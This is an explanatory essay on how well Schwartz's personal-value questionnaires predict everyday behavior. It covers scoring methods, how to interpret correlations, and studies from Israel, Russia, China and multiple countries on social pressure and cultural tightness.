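# Do abstract personal values predict everyday behavior?

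## What value surveys measure and what it means to predict behavior

Personal values are broad goals, such as security, success or kindness, that a person holds to be important across the situations of life. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires, in which people rate how much such goals matter to them. Much of this work rests on a theory that Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published in 1992, and on the questionnaires he built around it. The theory treats values as guides to action, so people who rate kindness highly should act kindly more often than people who do not. Research has borne this out only in part. The links between values and behavior have usually come out weak to moderate, according to Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*

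Value surveys may predict behavior poorly because respondents rate values such as helpfulness in general, whereas behavior consists of particular acts, such as driving a colleague to the airport on the day of a deadline. In *Value Priorities and Behavior*, Schwartz (1996) grants that a general goal can hardly predict a single act, because so much in the situation affects it. He also suspects that values have little influence unless they conflict, and that people otherwise follow habit. An act also involves more than one value. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at once while sacrificing some pleasure, independence and excitement. On this account, the balance among all these values guides the act, and the strength of any one of them only partly explains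 it.

### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived his values from three requirements of human life that he considered universal: the needs of the body, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, because people who never restrained their impulses could not get along or hold a group together. He arrived at ten value types, each a set of narrower values that share a goal.

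Some of these goals fit together and others clash. Seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others, but it is compatible with seeking authority over them. Schwartz therefore arranged the types in a circle. Neighboring types share a motive, and the farther apart two types are, the more pursuing one hinders pursuing the other. The circle also divides into four higher-order groups, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. The table below lists the types in order around the circle, so the types in the first and last rows are also neighbors.

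| Value type | What it aims at | Higher-order group | In the 2012 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change | Unchanged |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement | Unchanged |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Unchanged |
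| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources; face (one's public image), on the border with security |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation | Tradition; humility, on the border with self-transcendence |
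| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum, so researchers can divide it into as many types as suits their purpose. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided it into nineteen and tested the finer division on 6,059 people in ten countries. One reason for the change was that a single security score can hide which kind of security predicts an attitude. In a study from Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the security of society tended to expect harm from immigration, but concern for personal safety did not predict that view.

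Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* cites samples from 67 nations as evidence for the circle. This evidence shows how people's ratings of different values relate to one another, but their behavior may not follow the same pattern.

### Two ways of asking

In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents rate abstract terms as guiding principles in their own lives. Each term comes with a brief explanation; "pleasure", for example, is explained as the gratification of desires. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Respondents first choose their most and least important values, which anchor the other ratings. The current version has 57 items, and the score for a value type is the average of its items.

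The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures values without using the word "value". Respondents read descriptions of people, such as someone who cares about having new ideas and doing things in an original way, and rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). A high rating for this person counts toward self-direction. The PVQ-40 uses 40 portraits to score the ten value types, and the PVQ-RR uses 57, three for each of the nineteen values. Schwartz designed the portraits for people who struggle with abstract terms and simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood it.

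The SVS and PVQ formats rest on different assumptions about self-knowledge. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explains that the SVS works only if people have put their values into words for themselves. The PVQ only requires them to recognize their values in somebody else.

With either questionnaire, raw ratings are a poor measure of priorities, because some people call nearly everything important and others use the middle of the scale. Researchers therefore usually center the scores by subtracting each respondent's average rating over all values. For example, a respondent whose PVQ ratings average 4.2 and who rates benevolence 5.5 and power 2.5 has centered scores of +1.3 for benevolence and −1.7 for power. A second respondent also rates benevolence 5.5, but his ratings average 5.5, so his centered score is 0, meaning benevolence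 matters to him no more than his other values do on average. If tradeoffs among values guide behavior, the centered score should predict it, rather than the raw rating.

Some researchers are reluctant to discard a person's average rating. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that a person who gives low ratings throughout may care less about guiding principles, and that this could matter for outcomes such as well-being. Centering seems the better choice for questions about which of two goals a person favors, but it loses this information.

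### How to read a correlation

Studies of values and behavior mostly report correlations. A correlation (r) describes how closely two measures rise and fall together across people. It ranges from −1 (a perfect inverse linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect direct linear relation). In these studies, the two measures are how important a value is to people and how often they do things that express it. Researchers usually choose these acts in advance, picking ones that should each mainly express one value, and call them value-expressive behaviors.

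If scores on the value and the behavior both follow a normal distribution, the share of people above the median on the value who are also above the median on the behavior is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians. This share is 50% for r = 0, and about 53% for r = 0.1, 60% for r = 0.3 and 67% for r = 0.5. With a correlation of 0.3 between benevolence and helpfulness, an employer who hired from the upper half on benevolence would still find about four in ten recruits less helpful than the median applicant.

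Squaring r gives the share of variance (how much people differ) that the two measures have in common. For the three correlations, the shares are 1%, 9% and 25%. These percentages sound worse than the first set, but both sets describe the same data.

Imprecise measurement also lowers correlations. Psychologists call the precision of a score its reliability and often estimate it with a coefficient called alpha, which reflects how strongly the items correlate with one another. Schwartz reports an average alpha of 0.61 for the ten SVS scores and 0.64 for the PVQ-40 scores. An observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the value score had a reliability of 0.64 and the behavior were measured perfectly, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.4. Alpha may overstate the problem here because Schwartz deliberately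 chose varied items to cover broad goals. Still, he reports that when Israeli students completed both questionnaires, their two scores for power correlated at 0.60 and their two scores for conformity at only 0.44. Given this limited agreement between two measures of the same value, a correlation of 0.3 with actual behavior is less weak than it looks.

The strength of the link between values and behavior also varies by value. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found strong links for tradition and stimulation but only marginal ones for benevolence and achievement. A value's general importance to a person (trait) may also differ from its importance during a particular act (state).

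In this literature, "predict" often means only that two measures correlate, even when people gave both on the same day. Such a correlation doesn't show whether values influence behavior or the reverse. Schwartz describes influence in the opposite direction, with people coming to rate self-direction higher when their jobs leave them free to choose.

### The wave-shaped pattern

The circle predicts a pattern in how all ten types correlate with a behavior. From the type with the most positive correlation, the correlations should fall step by step in both directions around the circle until they reach the lowest. A plot of the correlations in circle order should therefore form a wave, or sinusoid.

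If the ten value types were spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and a behavior expressed exactly one of them, each type's correlation with the behavior would equal the peak correlation times the cosine of its angle from the peak. With a peak of 0.30, the correlations would be 0.24 for the two adjacent types, then 0.09, −0.09 and −0.24 for each successive pair, and −0.30 for the type directly opposite. Real values are not evenly spaced, and Schwartz claims to know only their order.

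Schwartz tested the idea with Liron Natan and Gary Bornstein on ninety students and describes the experiment in the 1996 chapter. The students completed the SVS and then divided money with an anonymous member of their group. The cooperative choice was 2.5 shekels for oneself and 2 for the other person. The alternatives were 3 and 1, which maximized one's own gain, or 2.5 and 0, which maximized the lead over the other person. Benevolence had the highest correlation with cooperating, 0.38, and power the lowest, −0.37. The other values largely fell into the expected order, with self-direction, stimulation, security and tradition near zero. The wave was uneven, since security lies next to power on the circle but barely correlated with cooperating.

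The two values were more telling in combination. Among students above the median on benevolence and below it on power, 87% cooperated. In the other three groups, between 35% and 43% did, so valuing benevolence highly made little difference among students who also valued power highly. Two of the four groups had only fourteen members each. Together, the six values that the researchers thought relevant accounted for 28% of the variance in the choice. Fitting six predictors to ninety people picks up some chance variation, and the standard adjustment for this lowers the figure to about 23%, which is still a lot for a single act.

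The peak shifts to a different value when the behavior changes. In a 1990 survey of Jewish voters in Israel, from the same chapter, people who valued self-direction were the most likely to support parties that stressed individual freedom, and people who valued tradition were the least likely. Valuing power had no clear relation to support for these parties. *Values and behavior*, a later test of the nineteen values in Russia, reports a wave in almost all cases. It also found that 18 of the 19 values correlated more positively with the behavior chosen to express them than with any other behavior.

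Some of this regularity comes from centering the scores. A person's centered scores average zero, so if some values correlate positively with a behavior, others must correlate negatively. Borg and Bardi cite a pooled analysis of personality studies in which power correlated at −0.57 with agreeableness when researchers had centered the ratings, and at −0.25 when they had not. Centering alone does not determine the order of the correlations, so the order is better evidence for the theory than the negative signs are. But values that people rate similarly also tend to have similar correlations with anything else, so a smooth wave across the ten values is weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations would be.

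### Who reports the behavior

In many studies the same person fills in the value questionnaire and then a list of behaviors. Anything that affects both sets of answers in the same way, such as a habit of choosing high numbers, a flattering self-image or a wish to look consistent, will raise the correlation between them, whether or not the behavior follows from the values. Psychologists call this shared method variance, and it doesn't have to be large to matter. If a value and a behavior are unrelated, but self-image accounts for 20% of the variance in each set of answers and pushes both in the same direction, the answers will still correlate at 0.2.

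Centering corrects value scores for a general habit of choosing high numbers, but not for the bias of someone who likes to think of himself as kind in particular, rates kindness highly, and remembers his kind acts better than his unkind ones. Schwartz acknowledges that people may pay lip service to values, and cites findings from Finland and Israel that the tendency to present oneself favorably was unrelated to the values people reported. These findings are reassuring about the value ratings, but they leave people's accounts of their own behavior untested.

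The usual remedy is to have a partner, peer or teacher describe the behavior, so that the respondent's self-image no longer directly affects both measures. But a partner doesn't see what happens at the office and a teacher doesn't see what happens at home, so the correlation may drop for reasons unrelated to values. It may also stay too high if a partner who has heard the respondent talk about kindness for years reports kind acts that never happened. Observing what people do, as in the money experiment, avoids both problems, but the result then depends on a single act.

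## The 2003 studies that found some values predict far better than others

In *Values and behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz examined which of the ten value types are most closely related to everyday behavior, and whether behaviors fit together and conflict in the same way values do. In three studies, they compared how important each value was to people with how often those people did things that should express it. They studied only common, recurring acts. These are a fairer test than a single choice because the effects of particular situations tend to cancel out over many occasions.

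The psychologist Ronald Fischer gives two typical items from this kind of research in a chapter for Roccas and Sagiv (2017), a collection also called *Values and Behavior*. Studying late at night before exams looks like an expression of achievement, and lending things to neighbors looks like benevolence.

Matching acts to values this way involves some guesswork about motives. In the same collection, Jan Cieciuch describes watching one person hand an object to another. An onlooker can't tell whether it is a gift, a loan or the return of something borrowed. Even if it is clearly a loan, the lender may want to help, want to be liked, or think he ought to lend it. On a questionnaire, all three lenders count as benevolent, so the correlation with benevolence weakens as more people lend for the last two reasons.

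### Which values predicted behavior

Bardi and Schwartz found that tradition and stimulation related strongly to the behaviors that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. So you can predict fairly well how often a person seeks excitement from how much he values it, but knowing how much he values the welfare of the people around him is little use in predicting how often he helps them.

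The behaviors were related to one another in much the same way as the values were, which extends the evidence for the value circle from ratings of values to reports of behavior.

Some of the values that people care about most had marginal links to behavior. The table shows the 2003 results beside the values' usual order of importance across cultures, taken from Macmillan's textbook table *Ten Cross-cultural Values, Ranked by Importance*.

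| Value type | Importance across cultures (1 = highest) | Link with behavior in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | Marginal |
| Self-direction | 2 | Moderate |
| Universalism | 3 | Moderate |
| Security | 4 | Marginal |
| Conformity | 5 | Marginal |
| Achievement | 6 | Marginal |
| Hedonism | 7 | Moderate |
| Stimulation | 8 | Strong |
| Tradition | 9 | Strong |
| Power | 10 | Moderate |

More important values tend to have weaker links to behavior. Treating the three grades as ranks gives a correlation of about −0.54 between a value's importance and the strength of its link. With only ten values, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about one time in ten. Self-direction and universalism are clear exceptions, since they rank second and third in importance but predict behavior better than achievement, which ranks sixth.

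Part of the strong result for tradition may come from the wording of the questionnaire. Roccas, Sagiv and Navon analyzed the SVS answers of 1,892 Israeli students who had also reported how religious they were. Two of the five tradition items, "respect for tradition" and "devout", together correlated at 0.73 with religiosity. Pairs of the other three items, which concern moderation, humility and accepting one's portion in life, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.14. Calling devoutness a guiding principle is close to reporting that one is religious, so we would expect that answer to correlate with religious practice. The strong link may therefore hold mainly for the religious part of tradition.

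Differences in reliability could also make some values look more predictive than others. Roccas and colleagues put the alphas of the ten-value questionnaires mostly between 0.50 and 0.80. If behavior were measured perfectly, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.35 at the bottom of that range and about 0.45 at the top. That difference is probably too small to make a strong link look marginal.

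### When someone else rated the behavior

The studies used observers' ratings of behavior as well as self-reports. Fischer notes that values correlated consistently more weakly with the observers' ratings, which he takes as a sign that the self-reports may be inflated.

Inflation may not explain the whole drop, because observers don't see everything, which can weaken the correlations. Fischer also warns of errors that can strengthen them. People tend to befriend those who share their values, so if a friend's own values affect what she notices, her report can correlate with the respondent's values even where the behavior doesn't. A generally good opinion of the respondent can also raise every rating she gives. For these reasons, the observer ratings are better evidence that values relate to behavior than of how strongly they do.

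The ranking suggests that self-flattery wasn't the main source of the correlations. Most people like to think of themselves as kind, and fewer take pride in being thrill-seekers. If the correlations arose mostly because people reported acts that fit a flattering self-image, benevolence should have had one of the strongest links to behavior. It had one of the weakest, although this could also happen if nearly everyone flattered themselves to the same degree.

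### The explanation from social pressure

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that some values predict behavior better than others because of normative pressure. A student who cares little about kindness may still lend her notes when a classmate asks, because she would lose friends if she refused. Nobody expects her to go skydiving, so whether she does depends much more on how much she values excitement. In support, they found weaker links between values and behavior for values that most people endorse and for acts that most people perform. They conclude that values motivate behavior, but that norms partly obscure the relation.

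This account could also explain some of the exceptions in the table. Many people highly value independence and tolerance, but their neighbors may not demand that they show either on an ordinary day. Achievement is only moderately important across cultures, but students face strong expectations to work before exams. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and a loose enough idea of what society expects could fit almost any ranking.

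Some related evidence suggests that outside constraints matter. Fischer describes a 2015 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) he conducted with Diana Boer, in which values correlated more strongly with personality traits in places relatively free of ecological, financial and institutional threats. Perhaps people can act on their priorities more freely when they face fewer constraints. However, the traits were measured with personality questionnaires rather than counts of particular acts, and poverty constrains people differently from a neighbor's disapproval.

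The evidence from 2003 is also indirect, because an act can be common without anyone pressing people to do it. Most people listen to music, for example, and they do it because they enjoy it. To test the explanation properly, researchers have to measure or vary the pressure itself. *Values and behavior*, the Russian study of the nineteen values, returned to the question, and a later study with partner ratings in four countries did not confirm the explanation.

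The correlations also don't establish that values motivate behavior, since behavior may change values too. Fischer reports a 2016 experiment by Mogan-Naidu, who assigned forty people either to do a breathing exercise together, as is common in religious practice, or to solve puzzles. The breathing group reported stronger conservation values and weaker self-direction. Forty people are too few to settle much, but if shared rituals make people more attached to conformity and tradition, the strong correlation between tradition values and behavior may arise partly because traditional practices strengthen those values.

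### Range restriction

The weak links for popular values may have a purely statistical cause. A correlation shrinks when people barely differ on one of the two measures, an effect statisticians call range restriction. If nearly everyone rates benevolence near the top of the scale, the ratings can't be of much use in telling who helps often from who helps rarely.

The size of the effect depends on the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Let r be the correlation in a group with the full spread of value scores, and let u be the ratio of the restricted standard deviation to the full one. The correlation in the restricted group is then:

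r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This result comes from dividing up the variance of the behavior. If that variance is 1 in the full group, the value accounts for r² of it and everything else accounts for 1 − r². Narrowing the spread of the value scores reduces the value's part to r²u² and leaves the rest unchanged. The new squared correlation, r′², is the value's share of the new total.

If r = 0.50 and the spread halves, so that u = 0.5, the numerator is 0.25 and the denominator is √(0.75 + 0.0625), or about 0.90. The correlation falls to about 0.28, and the share of variance explained drops from 25% to about 8%. But two people who differ by one point on the value still differ by the same amount as before, on average, in how often they act on it.

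Normative pressure can produce the same figure. Suppose that value ratings keep their full spread, but social expectations halve the effect of the value on behavior. The variance in behavior due to the value again falls to a quarter of its former size, the rest of the variance stays the same, and the correlation again drops from 0.50 to about 0.28. So correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

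The slope can help distinguish bunched ratings from social pressure. It is the average increase in how often people perform an act for each additional point on the value scale. If people's ratings of benevolence are only bunched together, the slope stays as steep as it would be in a more varied group, but it flattens if social pressure makes people help regardless of their values. Slopes for different values are hard to compare because lending things to neighbors and going to parties have no common unit. It would be better to study the same act under different amounts of pressure, such as how often people help a colleague when their manager is watching and when nobody would find out. If the slope were steeper in private, bunched ratings couldn't be the reason, because both settings would involve the same people with the same ratings.

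The two explanations are harder to separate when the behavior itself barely varies. Norms may be why nearly everyone helps, in which case the pressure to help causes the restricted range and the two are not alternatives. But the response scale may also be too coarse to distinguish someone who helps twice a week from someone who helps twice a day, since both might tick "very often". Counting acts would show these differences, and researchers could then test whether they are related to people's values. They could also ask respondents how much pressure they feel to perform each act, to learn whether an act is common because people feel obliged to do it or because they like doing it.

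### The weak result for benevolence

Benevolence is usually the most important value at the country level. Cieciuch remarks that if people lived by their highest values, the world would be an extremely friendly place, which it is not. Benevolence is also the value an observer would most like to rely on. Someone choosing a babysitter or a business partner wants to know who will be considerate, but most candidates will rate kindness highly. If those ratings are only marginally linked to behavior, they are little help in choosing among the candidates.

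Most people could value kindness and act kindly most of the time, and the correlation between the two would still be marginal, even close to zero, if the remaining differences in behavior had other causes. Someone who needs only ordinary neighborliness can expect it from most people without asking about their values. Value ratings would be more useful for predicting who helps when helping requires sacrifice and nobody is watching.

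If normative pressure explains the weak link, benevolence ratings should predict behavior better when that pressure is low. The money experiment Schwartz described in 1996 fits this prediction because the students chose anonymously and benevolence predicted cooperation better than any other value. Bunched benevolence ratings would have weakened that correlation too. But one small experiment is only weak evidence that benevolence predicts better when social pressure is low.

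People may also rate benevolence highly for reasons that have little to do with what they want. Cieciuch distinguishes values that people find desirable from values they actually desire. Someone who craves excitement may believe in tradition and conformity because his parents instilled them, and he will then act on those beliefs less than someone whose temperament agrees with them. Most children learn that they ought to be kind, so upbringing could easily explain a good deal of why people rate benevolence highly.

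*Value priorities and social desirability* reports separate studies in which 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students completed a value survey and the Marlowe–Crowne scale, which measures a tendency to give socially approved answers. People who scored higher on that scale gave higher ratings to benevolence, conformity, security and tradition, and lower ratings to hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, achievement and power. This is hard to reconcile with Schwartz's assurance that favorable self-presentation was unrelated to people's values in Finland and Israel. The ratings aren't necessarily false, since people who want to get along with others may sincerely value social harmony. The pattern also can't explain the 2003 ranking on its own, because tradition was one of the two best predictors even though its ratings rise with the tendency to give approved answers.

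The correlation may also vary within a group. Lee and colleagues later proposed that a value relates more strongly to behavior among people who consider it more important. If so, an exceptionally high rating for benevolence would be more useful to the person choosing a babysitter than the overall correlation suggests.

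## Partner ratings in four countries and the test of social pressure

The 2003 studies left open whether people's self-image inflates the correlations and whether social pressure explains why some values predict behavior poorly. Schwartz and colleagues examined both questions in *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior* (2017), a study of 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States. The participants came in pairs. Each person reported their own values, rated how often the other member of the pair performed various everyday acts, did a distraction task, and then rated their own behavior.

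The order of the tasks makes it harder for participants to match one set of answers to the other, but a distraction task can't correct a flattering self-image that a person sincerely believes.

Schwartz and colleagues combined the self-rating and the partner's rating into a single behavior score. This helps because each person sees acts that the other misses or forgets, and some of their errors cancel out. But the combined score still includes the self-rating, so it only reduces the shared-method problem.

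A short calculation shows how much of the problem can remain. If researchers put both ratings on the same scale and average them, a value's correlation with the average is:

r = (r_self + r_partner) / √(2 + 2c)

Here r_self and r_partner are the value's correlations with the two ratings, and c is the correlation between the ratings. Suppose a value is unrelated to a behavior, but self-image makes the value correlate at 0.20 with the self-rating and not at all with the partner's rating. If the two ratings correlate at 0.40, the value will correlate with their average at about 0.12, so more than half of the false correlation remains.

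The average can also hide a difference between the two ratings. If a value correlates at 0.40 with the self-rating and at 0.20 with the partner's, its correlation with the average is 0.36, which doesn't show that the link is half as strong with the partner's rating. Separate correlations for the two ratings are better evidence on whether self-reports exaggerate the link.

### Nineteen values and eighty-five acts

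The method of matching nineteen values to nineteen sets of acts goes back to *Values and behavior*, a 2014 study in which Schwartz and Tania Butenko asked 266 Russians how often in the past year they had performed each of 85 acts. Eighteen of the values correlated most positively with their own set of acts. Chance alone would have produced about one such match, so the result is strong evidence that the links are specific. Every value also correlated negatively with the acts that express opposing values. The data were all self-reported, but a general wish to look good can't easily explain why values correlated most positively with their own acts.

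The result was less clear in China. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) gave the same list of acts to 532 members of 31 ethnic minorities, about three quarters of them students. For example, keeping promises to friends or family represented the dependability part of benevolence, and looking for exciting activities to break up a routine represented stimulation. Respondents could also mark that they had never had a chance to perform an act, so that a lack of opportunity didn't count as a lack of interest.

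Eleven of the nineteen values correlated most strongly with the acts meant to express them, and only 27.3% of the expected negative correlations appeared. Yang and colleagues suggest that Chinese respondents may favor a middle way and avoid acting in ways that sharply conflict with their other values, and that some of the acts may have been less available to them than to Russians.

They also mention that they did not correct for people who choose high or low numbers throughout, which probably matters a great deal. People who valued independent thought reported following rules more often (0.51) than thinking independently (0.39). Independent thinkers have no obvious reason to be especially devoted to rules, but a habit of choosing high numbers would produce this sort of result.

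The Chinese correlations are also high because they are between latent factors, which estimate what a questionnaire would measure if it had no random error. The nineteen values correlated with their own acts at 0.53 on average. When the researchers predicted people's scores on the acts from their scores on the matching value, taking gender into account, the standardized coefficients (which can be read much like correlations) averaged only about 0.30. The lower figure is the relevant one for an employer, because a candidate's questionnaire scores include random error.

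### Adding the values on the other side

In 2017, the researchers tested Schwartz's claim that people act on the balance among their values. They predicted each behavior from both the value that favors it and the values on the opposite side of the circle. For acts that express power, the opposing values are benevolence and universalism.

The analysis first measures how much of the variance in a behavior the favoring value accounts for, then adds the opposing higher-order values to the same equation. If the theory is right, the favoring value should have a positive coefficient and the opposing values negative ones, and together they should account for more of the variance than the favoring value alone. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that some values do propel a behavior while others inhibit it.

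Pursuing wealth is a good example, and the Chinese correlations allow a rough calculation. Acts that express power over resources correlated at 0.74 with the matching value and at −0.45 with the caring part of benevolence. The two values had no significant correlation with each other. When two predictors are unrelated, the shares of variance they explain simply add up:

0.74² + (−0.45)² ≈ 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75

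The value placed on wealth alone accounts for about 55% of the variance, and adding the value placed on caring raises this to about 75%. If the two values were slightly correlated, at 0.1 in either direction, the total would be between 69% and 83%. All of these percentages are too high to expect from real questionnaire scores, for the reasons above. The relative gain is more informative. Adding the value placed on caring increased the explained variance by more than a third.

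The gain can also be tiny. Suppose that a value correlates with a behavior at 0.30, the opposing value correlates with it at −0.24, and the two values correlate with each other at −0.60. The general formula for two predictors is:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

R² is the share of variance in the behavior that the two values explain together, r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the behavior, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Here R² is about 9.6%, compared with 9% for the first value alone. The second value adds almost nothing because it can mostly be predicted from the first.

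So adding opposing values helps most when people differ in how strongly they feel the conflict between them. Some people want both wealth and the welfare of others, and some care about neither. A single rating can't distinguish ambitious people who are held back by concern for others from those who aren't. This fits the money experiment that Schwartz described in 1996, in which high benevolence went with cooperation mainly among students who placed little value on power. Adding opposing values should usually help less when researchers use centered scores, which already contain part of the tradeoff.

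### Do popular values predict less?

If social pressure explains the 2003 ranking, the links between values and behavior should also be weakest for the most popular values and the most common acts in other samples. Later researchers tested this by comparing the strength of each link with two indicators of pressure, the average importance of the value and the average frequency of its acts.

The 2014 Russian study did not find this pattern. In the 2017 study, neither the importance of a value nor how often people performed the acts that express it consistently affected how strong the links were. Yang and colleagues report that Italy was the only one of the four countries where the results supported the explanation. This is weak support, because four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a nearly one in five chance of producing at least one significant result even if there were no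 real effect.

The Chinese study found no significant relation with either indicator. The table lists its results from the strongest link to the weakest. A rank of 1 means the most important value or the most frequent set of acts. The last column gives the 2003 result for the broader value type.

| Value | Correlation with its acts | Importance rank | Frequency rank | Broader type in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
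| Conformity: interpersonal | 0.80 | 16 | 8 | Marginal |
| Achievement | 0.79 | 13 | 5 | Marginal |
| Universalism: tolerance | 0.75 | 6 | 6 | Moderate |
| Power: resources | 0.74 | 19 | 18 | Moderate |
| Conformity: rules | 0.72 | 9 | 1 | Marginal |
| Security: societal | 0.71 | 3 | 3 | Marginal |
| Tradition | 0.67 | 15 | 7 | Strong |
| Stimulation | 0.66 | 17 | 17 | Strong |
| Benevolence: dependability | 0.64 | 4 | 2 | Marginal |
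| Power: dominance | 0.62 | 18 | 19 | Moderate |
| Universalism: nature | 0.60 | 7 | 11 | Moderate |
| Benevolence: caring | 0.49 | 2 | 4 | Marginal |
| Humility | 0.39 | 14 | 12 | Strong |
| Self-direction: thought | 0.39 | 10 | 10 | Moderate |
| Hedonism | 0.33 | 11 | 15 | Moderate |
| Security: personal | 0.29 | 1 | 9 | Marginal |
| Universalism: concern | 0.25 | 8 | 13 | Moderate |
| Face | 0.15 | 12 | 14 | Moderate |
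| Self-direction: action | 0.07 | 5 | 16 | Moderate |

The rank correlation between a value's importance and the strength of its link to behavior is negative, as the explanation predicts, at about −0.34. The correlation between the frequency of the acts and the strength of the link is about +0.41, so common acts tended to have stronger links, contrary to the prediction. With nineteen values, neither correlation is significant.

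These tests could easily miss a real effect because they have only one data point per value, however many people take part. With nineteen points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, and a study would miss a true correlation of −0.50 roughly four times in ten. The results therefore do not rule out an effect of popularity. But if popularity were the main reason some values predict behavior better than others, the effect should have shown up more clearly over several samples.

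The 2003 ranking may not be stable. Conformity and achievement, both marginal in 2003, are near the top of the Chinese list. Benevolence predicts behavior fairly well in the Chinese data, and acting independently comes last. The questionnaires, acts and scoring differ too much for a strict comparison, but we should be wary of explaining why benevolence predicts behavior badly before we know that it generally does.

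Gender offers another way to test the effect of social expectations. Yang and colleagues describe an argument by Roccas and others that people deliberate more before doing something that doesn't suit their gender role. For example, society expects help less from men than from women. A man may still help out of habit, but if he has to think about it first, his values have more chance to affect the decision. Benevolence should therefore predict behavior better among men, and power better among women.

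Gender did not moderate the links in the 2017 study. In China, the link was significantly stronger among women for four of the nineteen values: both kinds of self-direction, hedonism and personal security. Gender made no significant difference for benevolence and power, where the argument's predictions are clearest.

### Strict and lenient cultures

Like the 2003 evidence, these tests rely on popularity, which is only an indirect sign of social pressure. It is more direct to compare countries that differ in how strictly they enforce their norms. Gelfand, a psychologist who studies these differences, calls a society tight if it has strong norms and tolerates little deviant behavior, and loose if its norms are weak and it tolerates more.

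Smith (2017), in *Cultural Values Versus Cultural Norms as Predictors of Differences in Helping Behaviors*, draws on a model by Leung and Morris in which values drive behavior mainly in weak situations and perceived norms drive it in strong ones. A funeral is a strong situation because almost everyone knows how to behave, so watching people there tells you little about their values. You may learn much more by watching them in a weak situation, such as a free afternoon. Tight cultures should put people in strong situations more often, so we can expect values to matter more in loose ones.

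*When guiding principles do not guide* (Elster and Gelfand, 2021) tested this using World Values Survey responses from 38,924 people in 24 nations. The researchers examined whether self-transcendence values predicted civic involvement and environmentally friendly behavior, and whether conservation values predicted religious behavior. All these links were significantly stronger in loose cultures and almost nonexistent in tight ones. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for the countries' individualism or economic output.

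This is the best evidence since 2003 for the pressure explanation, because it compares the same kinds of behavior under different amounts of pressure. The analysis also compares slopes, so more similar value ratings in tight countries can't explain the difference.

The evidence is still weaker than one would expect from the number of respondents, because tightness is a property of countries and the comparison rests on only 24 of them. Tight countries may also differ from loose ones in ways the researchers didn't control for. Less reliable answers in tight countries would flatten the slopes as well. The behavior was also self-reported, and people have more reason to claim that they follow norms where those norms are strict.

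Researchers also disagree about which countries are tight. Gelfand's index is based on asking people how strictly their compatriots follow and enforce norms. Uz's index measures how much people in a country vary in their values, norms and behavior. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* compares the two. On Gelfand's index, Portugal is tight and Estonia is loose, but on Uz's index, Estonia is the tightest of the four countries in the study and Portugal the loosest. The effect of tightness could therefore depend on the index used.

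Pressure can also vary among people in the same country. *The Link Between Personal Values and Frequency of Drinking* cites work by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which self-transcendence values related less to altruistic behavior among people who valued conformity highly. The paper attributes this to people feeling freer to act on their other values when conforming matters little to them. The finding supports the pressure explanation and does not depend on ranking countries.

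### What happened in the experiments

Experiments have only partly supported the cultural version. In *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values*, Elster and Ron (2025) experimentally induced personal values and social norms, then examined environmental behavior. They measured tightness in a first study of 762 people and manipulated it in a second study of 564. Only the values influenced people's intentions in loose contexts, while both values and norms did in tight contexts, where the researchers had expected the values to have little effect.

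This is hard to reconcile with the near absence of links in tight countries. Elster and Ron suggest that tight contexts may bring both values and norms to mind more readily. But the effects in their experiments appeared only in intentions, not in overt behavior, which leaves open whether tightness changes what people do.

A much larger experiment tested whether people in tight countries respond more to norms, as the cultural account assumes. In *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 16,089 people in 42 countries. Participants saw either one of three messages about how many others cared about the climate or acted to protect it, or an excerpt from *Great Expectations*. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information. To measure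 effort, they let participants sort up to eight pages of numbers, with a tree donated for each page.

Three messages and four outcomes gave twelve tests of whether tightness changed a message's effect. Three were significant before correction for the number of tests, and none were afterward. Two of those three ran opposite to the prediction. In loose countries, guessing how many compatriots saw climate change as an emergency and then learning the true figure raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points out of 100 compared with the control group, but it did not do so in tight countries.

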